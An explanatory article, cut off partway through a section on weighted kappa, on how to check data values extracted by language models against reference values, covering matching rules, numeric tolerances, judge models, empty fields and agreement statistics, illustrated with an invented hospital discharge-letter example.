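# Checking Data Values Generated by Language Models Against Reference Values: Statistical Methods and Their Limits

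## What is compared when a model's values are checked against a reference?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Most people know these models as chatbots, but researchers, hospitals and companies also use them to make data. They give the model a set of documents or a list of items, along with the columns they want, and the model fills in the table. Much can depend on the result. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) reviewed 27 papers from leading social science journals that used models this way, and found that the values most often went straight into the paper's main analysis.

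People can check the quality of such a table by comparing some of the model's values with reference values, which come from a source they have reason to trust. Most of the statistics for this comparison were developed before language models existed, to compare two human raters or two instruments.

### One record

In an invented example, a hospital wants a table of patients with a broken hip, and all it has is the doctors' discharge letters. One doctor wrote: "Mrs K. came in on 4 March 2026 with a broken hip. Haemoglobin 10.8 g/dL. She was in a great deal of pain. We operated the next day, and she has now gone on to a rehabilitation clinic." The model produced the following from this letter.

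| Field | Attribute type | Model's value |
|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin on arrival (g/dL) | numeric | 10.8 |
| Pain on arrival (none, mild, moderate, severe) | ordered category | severe |
| Discharged to (home, rehabilitation clinic, nursing home, other) | unordered category | rehabilitation clinic |
| Date of admission | date | 2026-03-04 |
| Penicillin allergy (yes, no) | unordered category | *(empty)* |

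Everything in the table about Mrs K. makes up one record. A record describes one case, which in other datasets might be a research paper, a company or a word. Each attribute of the case is a field, and the kind of value a field holds is its attribute type. Free text and lists are attribute types too.

What counts as a near miss depends on the data type. A haemoglobin value may differ from the true value of 10.7 by a tenth. "Moderate" in place of "severe" is off by one step on a four-level scale. "Nursing home" in place of "rehabilitation clinic" is simply wrong, because those categories have no order and so no distance between them. A date may be off by a day, or its day and month may be swapped, so that 4 March becomes 3 April.

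The empty field is correct. The doctor wrote nothing about penicillin, and that isn't evidence that Mrs K. tolerates it. If the model had put "no", it would have fabricated a value that the source doesn't contain. Leaving out the haemoglobin would have been the opposite error, an omission. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) counts the two separately because fabrication adds false information to a database, while omission loses true information.

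### Well-formed and wrong

Other software can use the model's values only if they arrive in a fixed format. Output in such a format is called structured output. The format is usually JSON, a plain-text notation that puts each value after the name of its field. The developer describes the fields in advance in a schema. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Structured Outputs*, states that the response will contain every required field and that any category will come from the allowed list, unless the model refuses to answer or the response hits its length limit. This guarantee covers only the form of the response, so the schema accepts either "mild" or "severe" for Mrs K.'s pain, and either 18.0 or 10.8 for haemoglobin, whichever is correct.

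Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, give the example of a musician whose occupations, according to the source, are country music artist and composer. An answer of "American country music artist" and "composer" passes every format check, but nothing in the source supports "American". They tested 21 models, and nearly all the output obeyed the schema. The best model got only 83.0% of values exactly right on ordinary text, 67.2% on text taken from page images and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. Part of the gap between following the schema and getting the values right comes from the strict matching rules. "United States" counted as an error where the reference had "American", and so did a correct item in the wrong place in a list.

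*ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes failures that harsh scoring cannot explain. One test document is a report of an investor's shareholdings, followed by several amendments. According to a note on page 2, an amendment marked as a restatement replaces the earlier tables in full. The correct value for one holding is 164,865, from the last restatement, but a system that overlooks the note returns 181,170 from the original table. The wrong value does appear in the document, for the right company and in the right format. The same oversight can cause errors in 308 of the document's 3,986 fields.

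Zhang and colleagues tested 18 systems, and even the most successful, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 5.5, extracted only 61 of 100 documents without an error, while its average score on individual values was 93.1%. They deliberately made the documents hard, and their company sells one of the tested systems, so the 61 is weak evidence about ordinary invoices. The gap between the two figures is more useful, because a table can be mostly right and still contain a wrong value in a large share of its records.

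### Where the two values come from

The model copied the haemoglobin and the admission date in Mrs K.'s record from the letter, so it only had to find them and write them in the required form. Her pain rating required a judgement, because the doctor wrote "a great deal of pain" and the model had to turn that into "severe". If the hospital added a field for the population of the patient's home town, and the letters named the town without giving its population, the model would have to recall or estimate the figure from its training.

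A single record can contain values of all three origins, and the output may not show where each value came from. The origin can also vary within a field from one record to the next. If a letter omits the haemoglobin and the model fills in a typical figure, a column of otherwise copied values contains an estimate that looks like the rest.

JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines a reference value as a value "used as a basis for comparison". It adds that this may be the true value, which is unknown, or a conventional one, which is known. Checkers therefore always use conventional values.

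The reference may be a known fact or an official figure, such as the census count for the town. In Zhang and colleagues' study, it was the data from which they had generated the documents. It may also be a value that people extracted from the same document, though people misread documents too. Or it may be a human-elicited rating, which researchers obtain by asking several people for a judgement and usually averaging the answers. Desai and colleagues also found researchers using the output of another computer program as the reference, often a ready-made tool that nobody had tested on the task. Agreement with an untested tool is weak evidence that the model's values are correct.

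Suppose now that the model's value is 4 and the reference value is 3. What the difference means depends on both origins.

| Model's value | Reference: official figure or known fact | Reference: people's extraction from the same document | Reference: people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | The model misread the document, or the document departs from the official figure | Somebody misread, or the field's definition allows both answers | Seldom a sensible comparison: people judged what the model only transcribed |
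| Judged | The model misjudged, or the text holds too little evidence of the fact | The model and the people applied the coding rules differently | The model departs from typical opinion, perhaps by no more than one person departs from another |
| Recalled | The model's figure is wrong, or it belongs to another year or definition | The model answered from memory where the document has a different value | The model misestimated what people would answer, or the researchers asked an unusual group |

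Copied values are the easiest to check because anyone can reread the source, but reviewers can still disagree over a definition. In *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI*, Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked four reviewers to check the manufacturer, vehicle models and model years that two small language models had extracted from 30 car recall notices. The reviewers gave full marks in 98.6% of 720 ratings. One notice named Peterbilt and Kenworth vehicles and referred readers to another report for the list of models. When a language model left the vehicle models field empty, three reviewers rated the result incorrect and one rated it mostly correct. The empty field was defensible because Peterbilt and Kenworth are brands, and rereading the notice would not have settled the disagreement.

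An official figure used as the reference may differ from the document the model read. If a letter gives 10.8 and the laboratory's database gives 10.3, a model that reports 10.8 has copied the letter correctly but has the wrong value for the patient. Whether that counts as an error depends on whether the hospital wants the value in the letter or the patient's actual value. If the reference is a rating, there is no document in which to look up the correct value, and a one-point gap on one record means almost nothing until the checker knows how much the raters differ from each other.

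Some fields have no reference. Megahed and colleagues had a model suggest future work not mentioned in a research paper. Since no correct answer existed, they asked the papers' authors to rate the suggestions for reasonableness and used the correctness scale for everything else.

### Reliability, agreement and validity

Reliability means getting the same answer when the process is repeated. Agreement means getting the same answer as the reference. Validity means that the field measures what its name describes.

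Testing reliability does not require a reference. The hospital can run the model on the same letters a second time and see whether it returns "severe" again. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends varying the model and the wording of the instructions as well, and it treats reliability as a precondition of validity. Answers are more consistent for some fields than for others. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) reports a test in which one model answered the same 44 questions about one paper eight times. On a scale where identical answers score 1, the average similarity was 0.664 overall and 0.750 for descriptive questions, whose answers are stated in the text.

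A model's scores can be highly reliable across runs and still barely agree with the reference values. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, matched 348 written submissions to the European Commission's consultation on AI regulation with the same respondents' survey answers. A model scored each submission from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights and the importance of explainable AI. The scores were nearly identical across five runs, with a reliability coefficient above 0.99 out of 1, but their correlations with the survey answers were between 0.03 and 0.18.

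Batzdorfer and Santagiustina do not attribute this to a failure of the model. The instructions asked how prominent a concern was in a public text, while the survey asked how strongly the respondent held it, and an organisation may have reasons to answer a survey differently from how it writes in public. Business associations in particular expressed more concern in their submissions than in the survey. The scores are close to useless as a measure of reported attitudes. They may still be a fair measure of public rhetoric, but the natural reference for that would be people's readings of the same texts.

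Agreement without validity is harder to notice, because the agreement scores are high. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) repeats an old warning that coders can consistently agree on the wrong thing, and James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, identifies biased or oversimplified guidelines as one cause. Suppose the hospital's rule is to enter "severe" whenever the doctor mentions a lot of pain. The model and a nurse will then agree on nearly every letter, but the column will record how doctors write about pain, and Mrs K. might have given a different answer if somebody had asked her on arrival.

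The risk grows when nobody has defined the concept. In 13 of the 27 papers that Desai and colleagues examined, researchers named what they wanted to measure in a word or short phrase and left the model to interpret it. Of the 50 measurement tasks in those papers, 38 included a comparison with another measure of the same concept, and 8 had no check. No coefficient can establish validity on its own. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that researchers can often only argue that their judges, rules and concepts should produce valid ratings.

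### The order of a check

Checking a model's values starts with choosing a reference, which can differ from field to field. Haemoglobin might be checked against the laboratory's database, discharge destination against a nurse's reading of the letters, and pain against several clinicians' ratings. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) advises researchers to decide at this point, from the intended use, how much agreement would be enough. Someone who sets the target afterwards can keep rewording the instructions until the result looks acceptable.

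The checker next needs matching rules, under which "4 March 2026" and "2026-03-04", for example, count as the same value. It then computes a measure for each field, suited to the field's attribute type, because one figure for the whole table would hide differences between fields. In a second test, Megahed and colleagues asked researchers to rate what a model had extracted from their own papers. Every summary scored 4 or 5 out of 5. For papers in the reliability engineering group, the field for type of data scored that high only 42.9% of the time, partly because the search had brought in papers that fitted none of the available categories.

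Someone also needs to read the disagreements themselves. Fang and colleagues had a model score how specific students' study goals were, from 0 to 2, and compared ten scores with those of experts. Three matched and seven were exactly one point too high. One of the model's explanations suggested why, since it gave credit for a goal being measurable and actionable, which are separate from being specific. Refining the instructions eventually raised the agreement coefficient from 0.222 to 0.894, where 1 is perfect agreement.

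With only ten conversations, one more match would have raised the raw agreement from 30% to 40%. The next step is to estimate this uncertainty, and James recommends reporting a confidence interval, a range of plausible values, with every agreement figure.

The remaining step is to decide, again field by field, what the data may be used for. The hospital might accept the dates and haemoglobin values as they stand, use the pain column only to pick out letters for a nurse to read, and take the town populations from the census. Fang and colleagues warn that errors can bias regression coefficients even when the apparent accuracy is high, so a column good enough for picking out letters may still be unfit for a regression.

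## How is each value matched to its reference before scoring?

The hospital can ask a nurse to fill in the same columns as the model, using the same discharge letters, and then compare the two tables cell by cell. A program that compares them character by character will count many correct values as errors, because the nurse writes "4/3/2026" and "rehab" where the model writes "2026-03-04" and "rehabilitation clinic". A program whose matching rules are too loose will accept wrong values. The final percentage therefore depends on the matching rules as well as on the model, and two checkers can report quite different results from the same pair of tables.

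### Putting both values in the same form

Normalisation means rewriting both values in one agreed form before comparing them. For text, this usually starts with standardising capitals, spaces and punctuation. Numbers may need a unit conversion. Some laboratories report haemoglobin in grams per decilitre and others in millimoles per litre, so 10.8 and 6.7 can be the same measurement. Converting 6.7 to grams per decilitre gives 10.796, which would still fail an exact match with 10.8.

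Dates can be hard to match because "4/3/2026" means 4 March in Britain and 3 April in the United States, and the characters alone don't show which the writer meant. If the software assumes the American order, it will misread the nurse's correct date. If it accepts either order, it will never catch a model that swaps day and month.

Categorical values, such as journal names, need a list of synonyms. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked three models with web search to write bibliographic records for 931 scientific papers, and compared nine fields of each record with publishers' and library databases. They wrote a normalisation rule for each field. They lowercased titles and removed formatting commands, put page ranges in one standard form, and required years to match in all four digits. They also compiled a table of 141 name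 variants for the 40 journals and conferences in the sample. They counted a value as correct if it matched any citable version of the paper, since a preprint and the journal article can differ in year and page numbers.

Across all the experiments, these rules settled 94.1% of the fields without human judgement. That figure covers every field that a rule could decide, including those the model left out, so it does not measure accuracy. In the main test, 83.6% of the fields were correct and another 10.1% were missing. The synonym table worked well. Of the 99 journal and conference names that it failed to match, 94 were the wrong journal or conference, and 5 differed only in form, such as "BMJ: British Medical Journal" for "BMJ".

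Rao and Callison-Burch found that 90.7% of author fields were correct when they compared only the first author's surname, but 79.6% when they required all authors' surnames to match. Of the records that failed only the stricter test, a third had a shortened author list, a real omission that the lenient rule missed. But 27% failed because of how a name was written, for instance whether "Ó" came before or after "Séaghdha", so the strict rule also counted some correct names as errors.

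Identifiers such as patient numbers need the strictest matching. A number that is one digit off belongs to another patient, so it should get no credit. Normalisation can also cause false matches. If a program reads the patient number "00417" as a quantity, it drops the leading zeros, and the result may match a different patient whose number is 417.

### How close is close enough?

An absolute tolerance allows two numbers to differ by up to a fixed amount, such as 0.1 g/dL. A relative tolerance allows them to differ by up to a set percentage of the reference value. A rounding rule counts them as a match if they are equal after rounding to the same precision.

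Suppose one letter gives a haemoglobin of 10.8 g/dL on arrival and 10.3 at discharge. The hospital wants the arrival value, but the model copies the discharge value, 10.3.

| Rule | Largest difference allowed from 10.8 | Verdict on 10.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | error |
| Absolute, 0.1 g/dL | 0.1 | error |
| Relative, 0.5% | 0.054 | error |
| Relative, 2% | 0.216 | error |
| Relative, 5% | 0.54 | match |
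| Round both to whole numbers | depends on the values | error (10 against 11) |

With a 5% tolerance, the mistake counts as a match between 10.3 and 10.8, which favours the model in every later statistic. Rounding to whole numbers catches this mistake only because the two values happen to fall on either side of 10.5. It would still match a model value of 11.4 to a reference of 10.6, which are further apart, because both round to 11.

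Rameshbabu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Papers to Property Tables*, give their rule as a formula. They had a model extract 37 fields per experiment from 30 articles on how metal alloys break under sudden impact. After converting the units, they accepted a number x against a reference value r if

|x − r| / max(|r|, ε) < 0.005

which is a relative tolerance of 0.5%. The ε stands for a tiny number, 10⁻¹², and prevents a division by zero when the reference is 0. They chose 0.5% because it is small enough to reveal real mistakes and large enough to forgive rounding, unit conversion and the imprecision of reading values off a graph.

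Rameshbabu and colleagues did not apply the accepted tolerance consistently. In one article, the reference velocity is 594 metres per second and the model gave 590. They describe this difference of 0.67% as within the tolerance, but it is outside it. One value among 11,967 hardly affects their overall accuracy of 94.69%, but the mistake is a good reason to have a program decide whether each value matches once someone has chosen the limit.

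A relative tolerance also gives odd results when the scale's zero is arbitrary. If a model gives 21 °C and the reference is 20 °C, the value is 5% off and fails the 0.5% rule. In kelvin, which Rameshbabu and colleagues use for temperature, the same error is 294 against 293, or about 0.3%, and it passes. For a reference year of 2026, a 0.5% tolerance would accept any year within ten years.

Other projects set different tolerances. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026), which concerns studies of growing two crops together, allows 2% after unit conversion. In ExtractBench, Ferguson and colleagues allow 0.1% for amounts of money and similar quantities. Nobody can derive the right tolerance from statistics alone. For a haemoglobin that laboratories report to one decimal place, a tolerance of 0.05 g/dL covers rounding, and anything wider needs a reason based on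 how the hospital will use the numbers.

### When two texts mean the same

The simplest way to allow for small differences in free text is to count character edits. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1. Ferguson and colleagues count a similarity of 0.8 or higher as a match in fields where they expect typing errors.

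Edit distance works well for misspelt names but badly for medical terms. "Hypotension" and "hypertension" are two edits apart, which gives a similarity of 0.83, so low and high blood pressure would count as the same finding. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing but share hardly any letters in order. *From Pixels to Structure* (2026), which tests models that read records from document images, averages the score over several cutoffs so that the result does not depend on a single one. Averaging makes the score more stable, but it does not help with pairs like hypotension and hypertension, because comparing letters is the wrong method for them.

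Many projects use a second language model to judge whether the generated value and the reference value are equivalent. This judge receives both values and a description of the field. The checker can also give it instructions for that field, such as treating "Inc" and "Incorporated" as the same.

The judge may give verdicts between correct and incorrect, and evaluators must decide how to count them. In *From archive to resource*, Vieira-Vieira, Schneider Chernov and colleagues (2026) had models extract details of animal experiments from more than 400 old study reports at the drug companies Bayer and Roche. If the reference was "Oral Gavage" (dosing through a tube into the stomach) and the model gave only "Oral", the judge was to call the value partially correct. The final scores counted partially correct values as full matches.

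A hypothetical model with 80 full matches, 15 partial matches and 5 errors would score 95% under their rule, which counts partial matches as correct, and 80% under a strict one. On 39 reports that Bayer had not used to develop its instructions, the model's values combined with the company's existing database reached an average precision of 95.1% over 28 fields. Precision is the share of supplied values that are correct, and here "Oral" counts as correct when the reference is "Oral Gavage". Whether that is acceptable depends on the use. The companies want to find old control animals comparable to those in a new study, and an animal that received a substance in its food may not be comparable to one that received it through a tube, though both routes are oral.

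### Checking the judge

A judge model can make mistakes, and the most direct check is to have a person decide a sample of the same cases without relying on the judge's answers. Rao and Callison-Burch used a small Google model to judge the fields that their rules could not settle. The model classified a value as partially correct if it overlapped meaningfully with a correct one, as taken from another paper if it didn't overlap but clearly came from a different paper, and as fabricated otherwise.

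One person then labelled 521 of these fields by the same two questions and agreed with the judge on 419 of them, or 80.4%. (Kappa, a measure that allows for agreement by chance, was 0.67.) The disagreements were far from random:

| Field | Fields re-labelled | Agreement between judge and person |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 56 | 100% |
| Title | 157 | 96.8% |
| Pages | 65 | 81.5% |
| DOI (the publication's permanent identifier) | 76 | 61.8% |
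| Type of publication | 39 | 5.1% |

In 37 disagreements, a model had entered "misc" for a journal article, which the judge called fabricated and the person called partially correct. Many of the disagreements over DOIs involved papers with both a preprint and a published version, where the judge treated the other version's DOI as belonging to a different paper and the person did not. Disagreements like these are a problem with the instructions, and adding a sentence to the instructions might remove most of them.

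The 80.4% agreement between the judge and the person applies only to difficult cases, because the rules had already settled the easy ones. If the two disagree on about a fifth of the 5.9% of fields that reached the judge, the disputed labels make up roughly 1% of all fields, and they concern only the kind of error. In this study only a rule could mark a value correct, so the judge had no influence on the share counted as correct, 83.6%. The drawback is that the rules counted many titles with minor differences of form as not correct.

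A judge that decides whether values are correct can distort the headline figure itself, and there the checker can try to correct for its errors. This takes two quantities, which the checker estimates from cases with known answers. Sensitivity is the share of true matches that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of non-matches that it rejects. If the judge accepts a share p of all values, the standard estimate of the true share is

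(p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge accepts 60% of the values, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. The estimated share of values that actually match their references is 0.30 / 0.65, or about 46%, so the judge's errors raise the acceptance rate by about 14 percentage points.

*SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) used a correction of this kind. Its models extracted the findings and limitations of research papers, which a paper can express in many ways, and a judge compared the extracted items with those that researchers had listed. Zabaleta and Lin estimated the judge's errors from 29,724 labelled decisions on 100 papers. The correction becomes unreliable when the judge is little better than chance, because its denominator then approaches zero. They therefore accepted an estimate only if the denominator exceeded 0.10 and the confidence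 interval was narrower than 0.50. Of 88 estimates, 69 passed. The second condition is loose, since an estimate of 0.30 could pass with an interval from 0.06 to 0.54.

It also helps to know what score people would get under the same rules. Avram, Glickman and Yom-Tov (2026), in *Learning to structure data from user-generated thematic corpora*, had two people fill in the same fields for posts from health forums on Reddit and scored one person against the other. Exact matching of single values, such as age, gave an agreement of 1.00, and comparing lists gave 0.78. For free text, such as emotional state, a judge model rated the similarity from 0 to 10, and the average, divided by 10, was 0.45. A model that scored 0.45 on free text would thus do about as well as a second person. The low figure may reflect real disagreement between the two people or overly strict ratings by the judge model, and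 we can't tell which from the score alone.

### Lists in a different order

Matching list items by position can count correct values as errors. If Mrs K.'s letter lists her medicines as paracetamol, enoxaparin and calcium, and the model returns enoxaparin, calcium and paracetamol, a program that matches by position finds three errors even though the answer is correct. Similarly, if the model skips the first line of a receipt with twenty different items, every later line moves up one place and is marked wrong.

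Singh and colleagues deliberately compare lists by position, because they regard the order of items in a receipt, a timeline or a conversation as part of what the model has to extract. The order of Mrs K.'s medicines doesn't matter, so the checker should treat that list as a set. If the model returns the three correct medicines plus omeprazole, it has found all three in the reference, and three of its four items are right. Zabaleta and Lin compare lists of labels using the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of items in both lists by the number that appear in either, here 3 out of 4.

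When the data is a list of records, such as medicines that may each have a dose and a frequency, the checker must match each of the model's records to a reference record before comparing the doses. One way is to pair records by a key, such as the medicine's name. Another is to find the pairing with the greatest total similarity across all fields. The Hungarian algorithm is a standard method for doing this.

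The matching method affects what kind of error appears in the results. Suppose the nurse writes "enoxaparin 40 mg" and the model writes "Clexane 40 mg", which is a brand name for the same drug. Pairing by exact name leaves both records unmatched, so they count as one omission and one fabrication. Pairing by overall similarity matches them, so the result is one mismatched name with a correct dose. However, pairing by similarity may also match two different drugs because their doses happen to agree.

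Lists also change the number of comparisons. Roche's part of the archive study covered 202 reports, but some described work at several test facilities. Vieira-Vieira and colleagues scored each facility separately, so the test facility field had 220 comparisons.

### One rule per field: ExtractBench

Ferguson and colleagues combine these rules in one system, whose schema also contains a scoring rule for each field. Codes must match exactly, status words must match except for capitalization, counts must be equal, amounts may differ by up to 0.1%, and a judge decides whether free text matches. For lists of records, the judge also pairs the model's items with the reference items and reports any left unmatched on either side.

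The system was tested on 35 documents with 2,076 pages, from which three annotators had extracted 12,867 values in 67.9 hours. The documents were company filings with the American financial regulator, loan agreements, research papers, CVs and sports results. Six models, all from early 2026 or before, each attempted every document, and 107 of the 210 attempts produced output in a valid format. The company filings have a schema of 369 fields, and no model produced valid output for any filing.

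A field passed if its score reached the threshold set by its rule, and every field of an invalid answer counted as failed. Across the six models, 4.6% of fields passed. The figure was 28.0% without the company filings and 72.9% among valid answers. Ferguson and colleagues warn against reading the 72.9% as what the models could achieve if every answer were correctly formatted, because the valid answers tended to come from easier documents.

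The sports results show most clearly how matching rules affect a score. Of 30 answers, 27 (90%) were valid, but only 45 of 360 fields (12.5%) passed. Ferguson and colleagues explain that scoring whole lists penalises differences in structure even when the individual values are largely correct, so the pass rate does not mean that seven in eight values were false. The rate counts the schema's fields, 12 for each sports document, rather than the 12,867 individual values, and a long list of athletes takes up only a few fields. Counting every value separately would have given a much higher figure for the same answers.

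When they repeated the test with the providers' own structured output modes, the share of valid answers fell from 51% to 37%. The providers accept only some schemas, and all three rejected the one for CVs, so the guarantee OpenAI describes helps only if the service accepts the schema.

These model scores are out of date. Newer ones come from tests with different documents and rules, so the figures are not directly comparable. One of these tests is a second, unrelated ExtractBench from July 2026, which contains 370 documents and ignores the order of values. LlamaIndex's *Introducing ExtractBench* reports 93.6% for OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and 87.1% for Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8. LlamaIndex's own product came first with 95.6%, but this result calls for some caution because the company ran the test. The University of Basel's RISE benchmark includes images of nurses' duty rosters,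 on which GPT-6 Astra scored 96.04 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.39.

Interfaze's *Introducing the Structured Output Benchmark (SOB)* reports that on Singh and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.4 produced valid output 99.3% of the time, got 79.8% of the values right and completed 46.9% of the records without an error. Zhang and colleagues write that they built a harder test because many systems now exceed 95% on most existing ones.

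### Empty fields

ExtractBench distinguishes between fields that contain a value, fields that are null because the model explicitly marked them as empty, and fields that are missing from the output. Distinguishing null from missing fields helps find the cause of an error. A null suggests that the model looked for a value and found none, whereas a missing field may mean that the output ended too early.

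For the arithmetic it is enough to know whether each side has a value, which leaves five possible outcomes:

| | Reference has a value | Reference is empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Model gives a value** | match (m) or wrong value (w) | fabrication (f) |
| **Model leaves it empty** | omission (o) | joint absence (j) |

The checker can then calculate agreement in two ways:

Including joint absences: (m + j) / (m + w + o + f + j)

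Excluding joint absences: m / (m + w + o + f)

Suppose that only 5 of 100 letters state whether the patient has a penicillin allergy. The model gets one of the five right, gets one wrong, and misses the other three. It also invents an answer for two letters that don't mention penicillin. The remaining 93 cells are empty in both the model's output and the reference. Agreement including these joint absences is (1 + 93) / 100, or 94%, and 93 of those points come from empty cells. Excluding them, agreement is 1 out of 7, or 14%. A program that left the whole column blank would score 95% with joint absences included, higher than the model, and 0% with them excluded.

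Neither formula is wrong, but the second gives no credit for a correctly empty cell. Leaving a cell empty when there is no value is a success, particularly if the alternative is an invented allergy. It is safer to report missed and fabricated values separately. In the example, the model missed 3 of the 5 values that existed (60%) and fabricated values for 2 of the 95 letters that had none (2.1%).

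Published figures differ in whether they count matching blanks as correct, and papers often don't point this out. Rameshbabu and colleagues count an empty cell as correct if they had confirmed that the source has no value. One of their source articles describes ten experiments and gives a strain rate for only three. The model entered those three and correctly left the other seven blank, but a model that left the whole column blank would still have scored seven out of ten. They also count matching blanks as agreement when they compare two models, so their 88.76% agreement between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 includes cells that both models left blank.

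*Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* leaves out joint absences. Its factual rate is the share of the model's filled cells for which the reference also has a value, (m + w) / (m + w + f). Its completeness rate is the share of the reference's filled cells that the model also filled, (m + w) / (m + w + o). Neither rate depends on whether the two values agree, which a separate similarity score measures. For the penicillin column, the factual rate is 2 out of 4 and the completeness rate is 2 out of 5.

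Vieira-Vieira and colleagues also recorded joint absences, but kept them out of precision and recall (the share of existing values that the model finds). Leaving them out exposes weak results in fields that reports seldom mention. For the method of anaesthesia, the Bayer system had a recall of 55.7% and a precision of 32.5%, so about two in three of the values it supplied were wrong or had no counterpart in the reference. In one of Roche's fabrications, the model entered Mauritius as the supplier of the animals when reports mentioned "Mauritian cynomolgus monkeys" but named no supplier.

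The checker also has to know what an empty cell in the reference means. The nurse may have read the whole letter and found nothing about penicillin, or may have run out of time before reaching that column. In the second case, a model that correctly reports an allergy will appear to have fabricated it. Vieira-Vieira and colleagues wrote "Not Available" when they had confirmed that a value was absent, and the hospital could ask its nurse to do the same.

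## Which measures suit categories?

Suppose the hospital adds a field for whether the patient lives alone. The model and a nurse each fill it in from the same 100 letters. After the checker applies the matching rules, the result is four counts.

| | Nurse: yes | Nurse: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Model: yes** | 45 | 5 |
| **Model: no** | 5 | 45 |

Statisticians call this a confusion matrix. All the usual measures for a yes-or-no field use these four counts, but in different formulas, so their results for the same field can differ greatly.

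### Matches and errors

Percent agreement is the share of records on which the model and the nurse gave the same value, here (45 + 45) / 100, or 90%. It doesn't depend on which of them is right, and it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error.

Recall and precision measure the two kinds of error separately, and both treat the nurse's value as correct. Medical researchers call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value" (PPV). The nurse and the model each marked 50 records "yes", and 45 of those records were the same, so both measures are 90%. The hospital needs high sensitivity if it wants to arrange a home visit for everyone who lives alone, and a high PPV if it mainly wants to avoid pointless visits.

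The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity)

For "lives alone", F1 is 0.90. F1 leaves out records that both sides marked "no", which suits fields where "no" is the default. But it doesn't show whether precision or recall is low.

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts for accounts of harm from AI. Two researchers then checked 100 of its decisions, half of them on posts it had flagged. In this sample, the model flagged 35 posts correctly and 15 wrongly, and missed one, which gives a PPV of 0.70, a sensitivity of 0.97 and an F1 score of 0.81. A model with a PPV of 0.97 and a sensitivity of 0.70 would have the same F1 score but would miss 30% of the accounts. That would have been much worse for this project, because a later step could remove false flags but could not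 recover missed posts.

The 0.97 also depends on the sampling method. In the full collection, the model flagged only about one post in ten. If it missed one account in every 50 unflagged posts, as it did in the sample, it missed roughly 100,000 and found about 400,000, which would put the sensitivity near 0.80. That estimate is uncertain because it rests on a single missed post. When a checker samples by the model's values, the sample's PPV applies to the full dataset, but its sensitivity doesn't.

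For a field with several categories, such as discharge destination, the checker computes these measures for each category, counting all the others as "no".

### Agreement beyond chance

Two sides can match without either of them reading the letters. If the nurse and the model each tossed a coin for "lives alone", they would agree on about half the records. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, measures how much of the possible agreement above chance the two sides reached:

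κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if each side kept its own share of "yes" and "no" answers but assigned them to records at random. The nurse and the model each wrote "yes" for 50% of patients, so Pₑ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

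Correcting for chance agreement makes it easier to compare questions with different numbers of possible answers. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), two people classified the failures of AI systems that store information for later use. They agreed on 83.3% of cases when deciding whether a failure was of one particular kind, and on 50.0% when choosing from the full list of categories. Kappa was almost the same, 0.43 and 0.42, because random matches are rarer with more categories.

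Kappa gives the same result whichever rater is treated as the reference, so how to interpret it depends on where the reference values came from. In *Trace2Eval* (2026), two people graded the work of AI coding agents, and a third assigned the final grades after reviewing the work and both sets of grades. The study reports kappa between the two people, between an AI grader and each person, and between every grader and the final grades. Only the comparisons with the final grades come close to measuring correctness, and they somewhat favour the people, because the third reviewer had seen their grades but not the AI's.

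Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, 0.10 for "lives alone". Dₑ is the disagreement expected between two values drawn at random from all the raters' answers. Here it is just over 0.50, so alpha is 0.80. Alpha pools the raters' answers, while kappa keeps each rater's base rates separate, but the difference is usually small. For example, if the nurse writes "yes" for 50 patients and the model writes it for those 50 and 20 others, kappa is 0.60 and alpha is 0.59.

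Alpha has the practical advantage of working with any number of raters and with missing ratings, for instance when each of five nurses has read only some of the letters. It also accepts different definitions of distance between two values, including distances between lists of labels. Because it treats all raters equally, researchers can add the model to a group of human raters and test whether its ratings fit with theirs, as *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) does.

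### Partial credit for ordered categories

For an ordered field such as Mrs K.'s pain rating, plain kappa penalizes a disagreement between "moderate" and "severe" as much as one between "none" and "severe". Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a weight that grows with the distance between the two categories. A miss by two steps counts twice as much as a miss by one under linear weights, and four times as much under quadratic weights. The coefficient treats the reference as one more rater and equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to that expected by chance.

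Suppose the nurse and the model both put 25 of the 100 patients at each pain level, and the model matches the nurse on 80 patients.

| The 20 misses | Plain kappa | Linear weights | Quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All by one step | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| All by two steps | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

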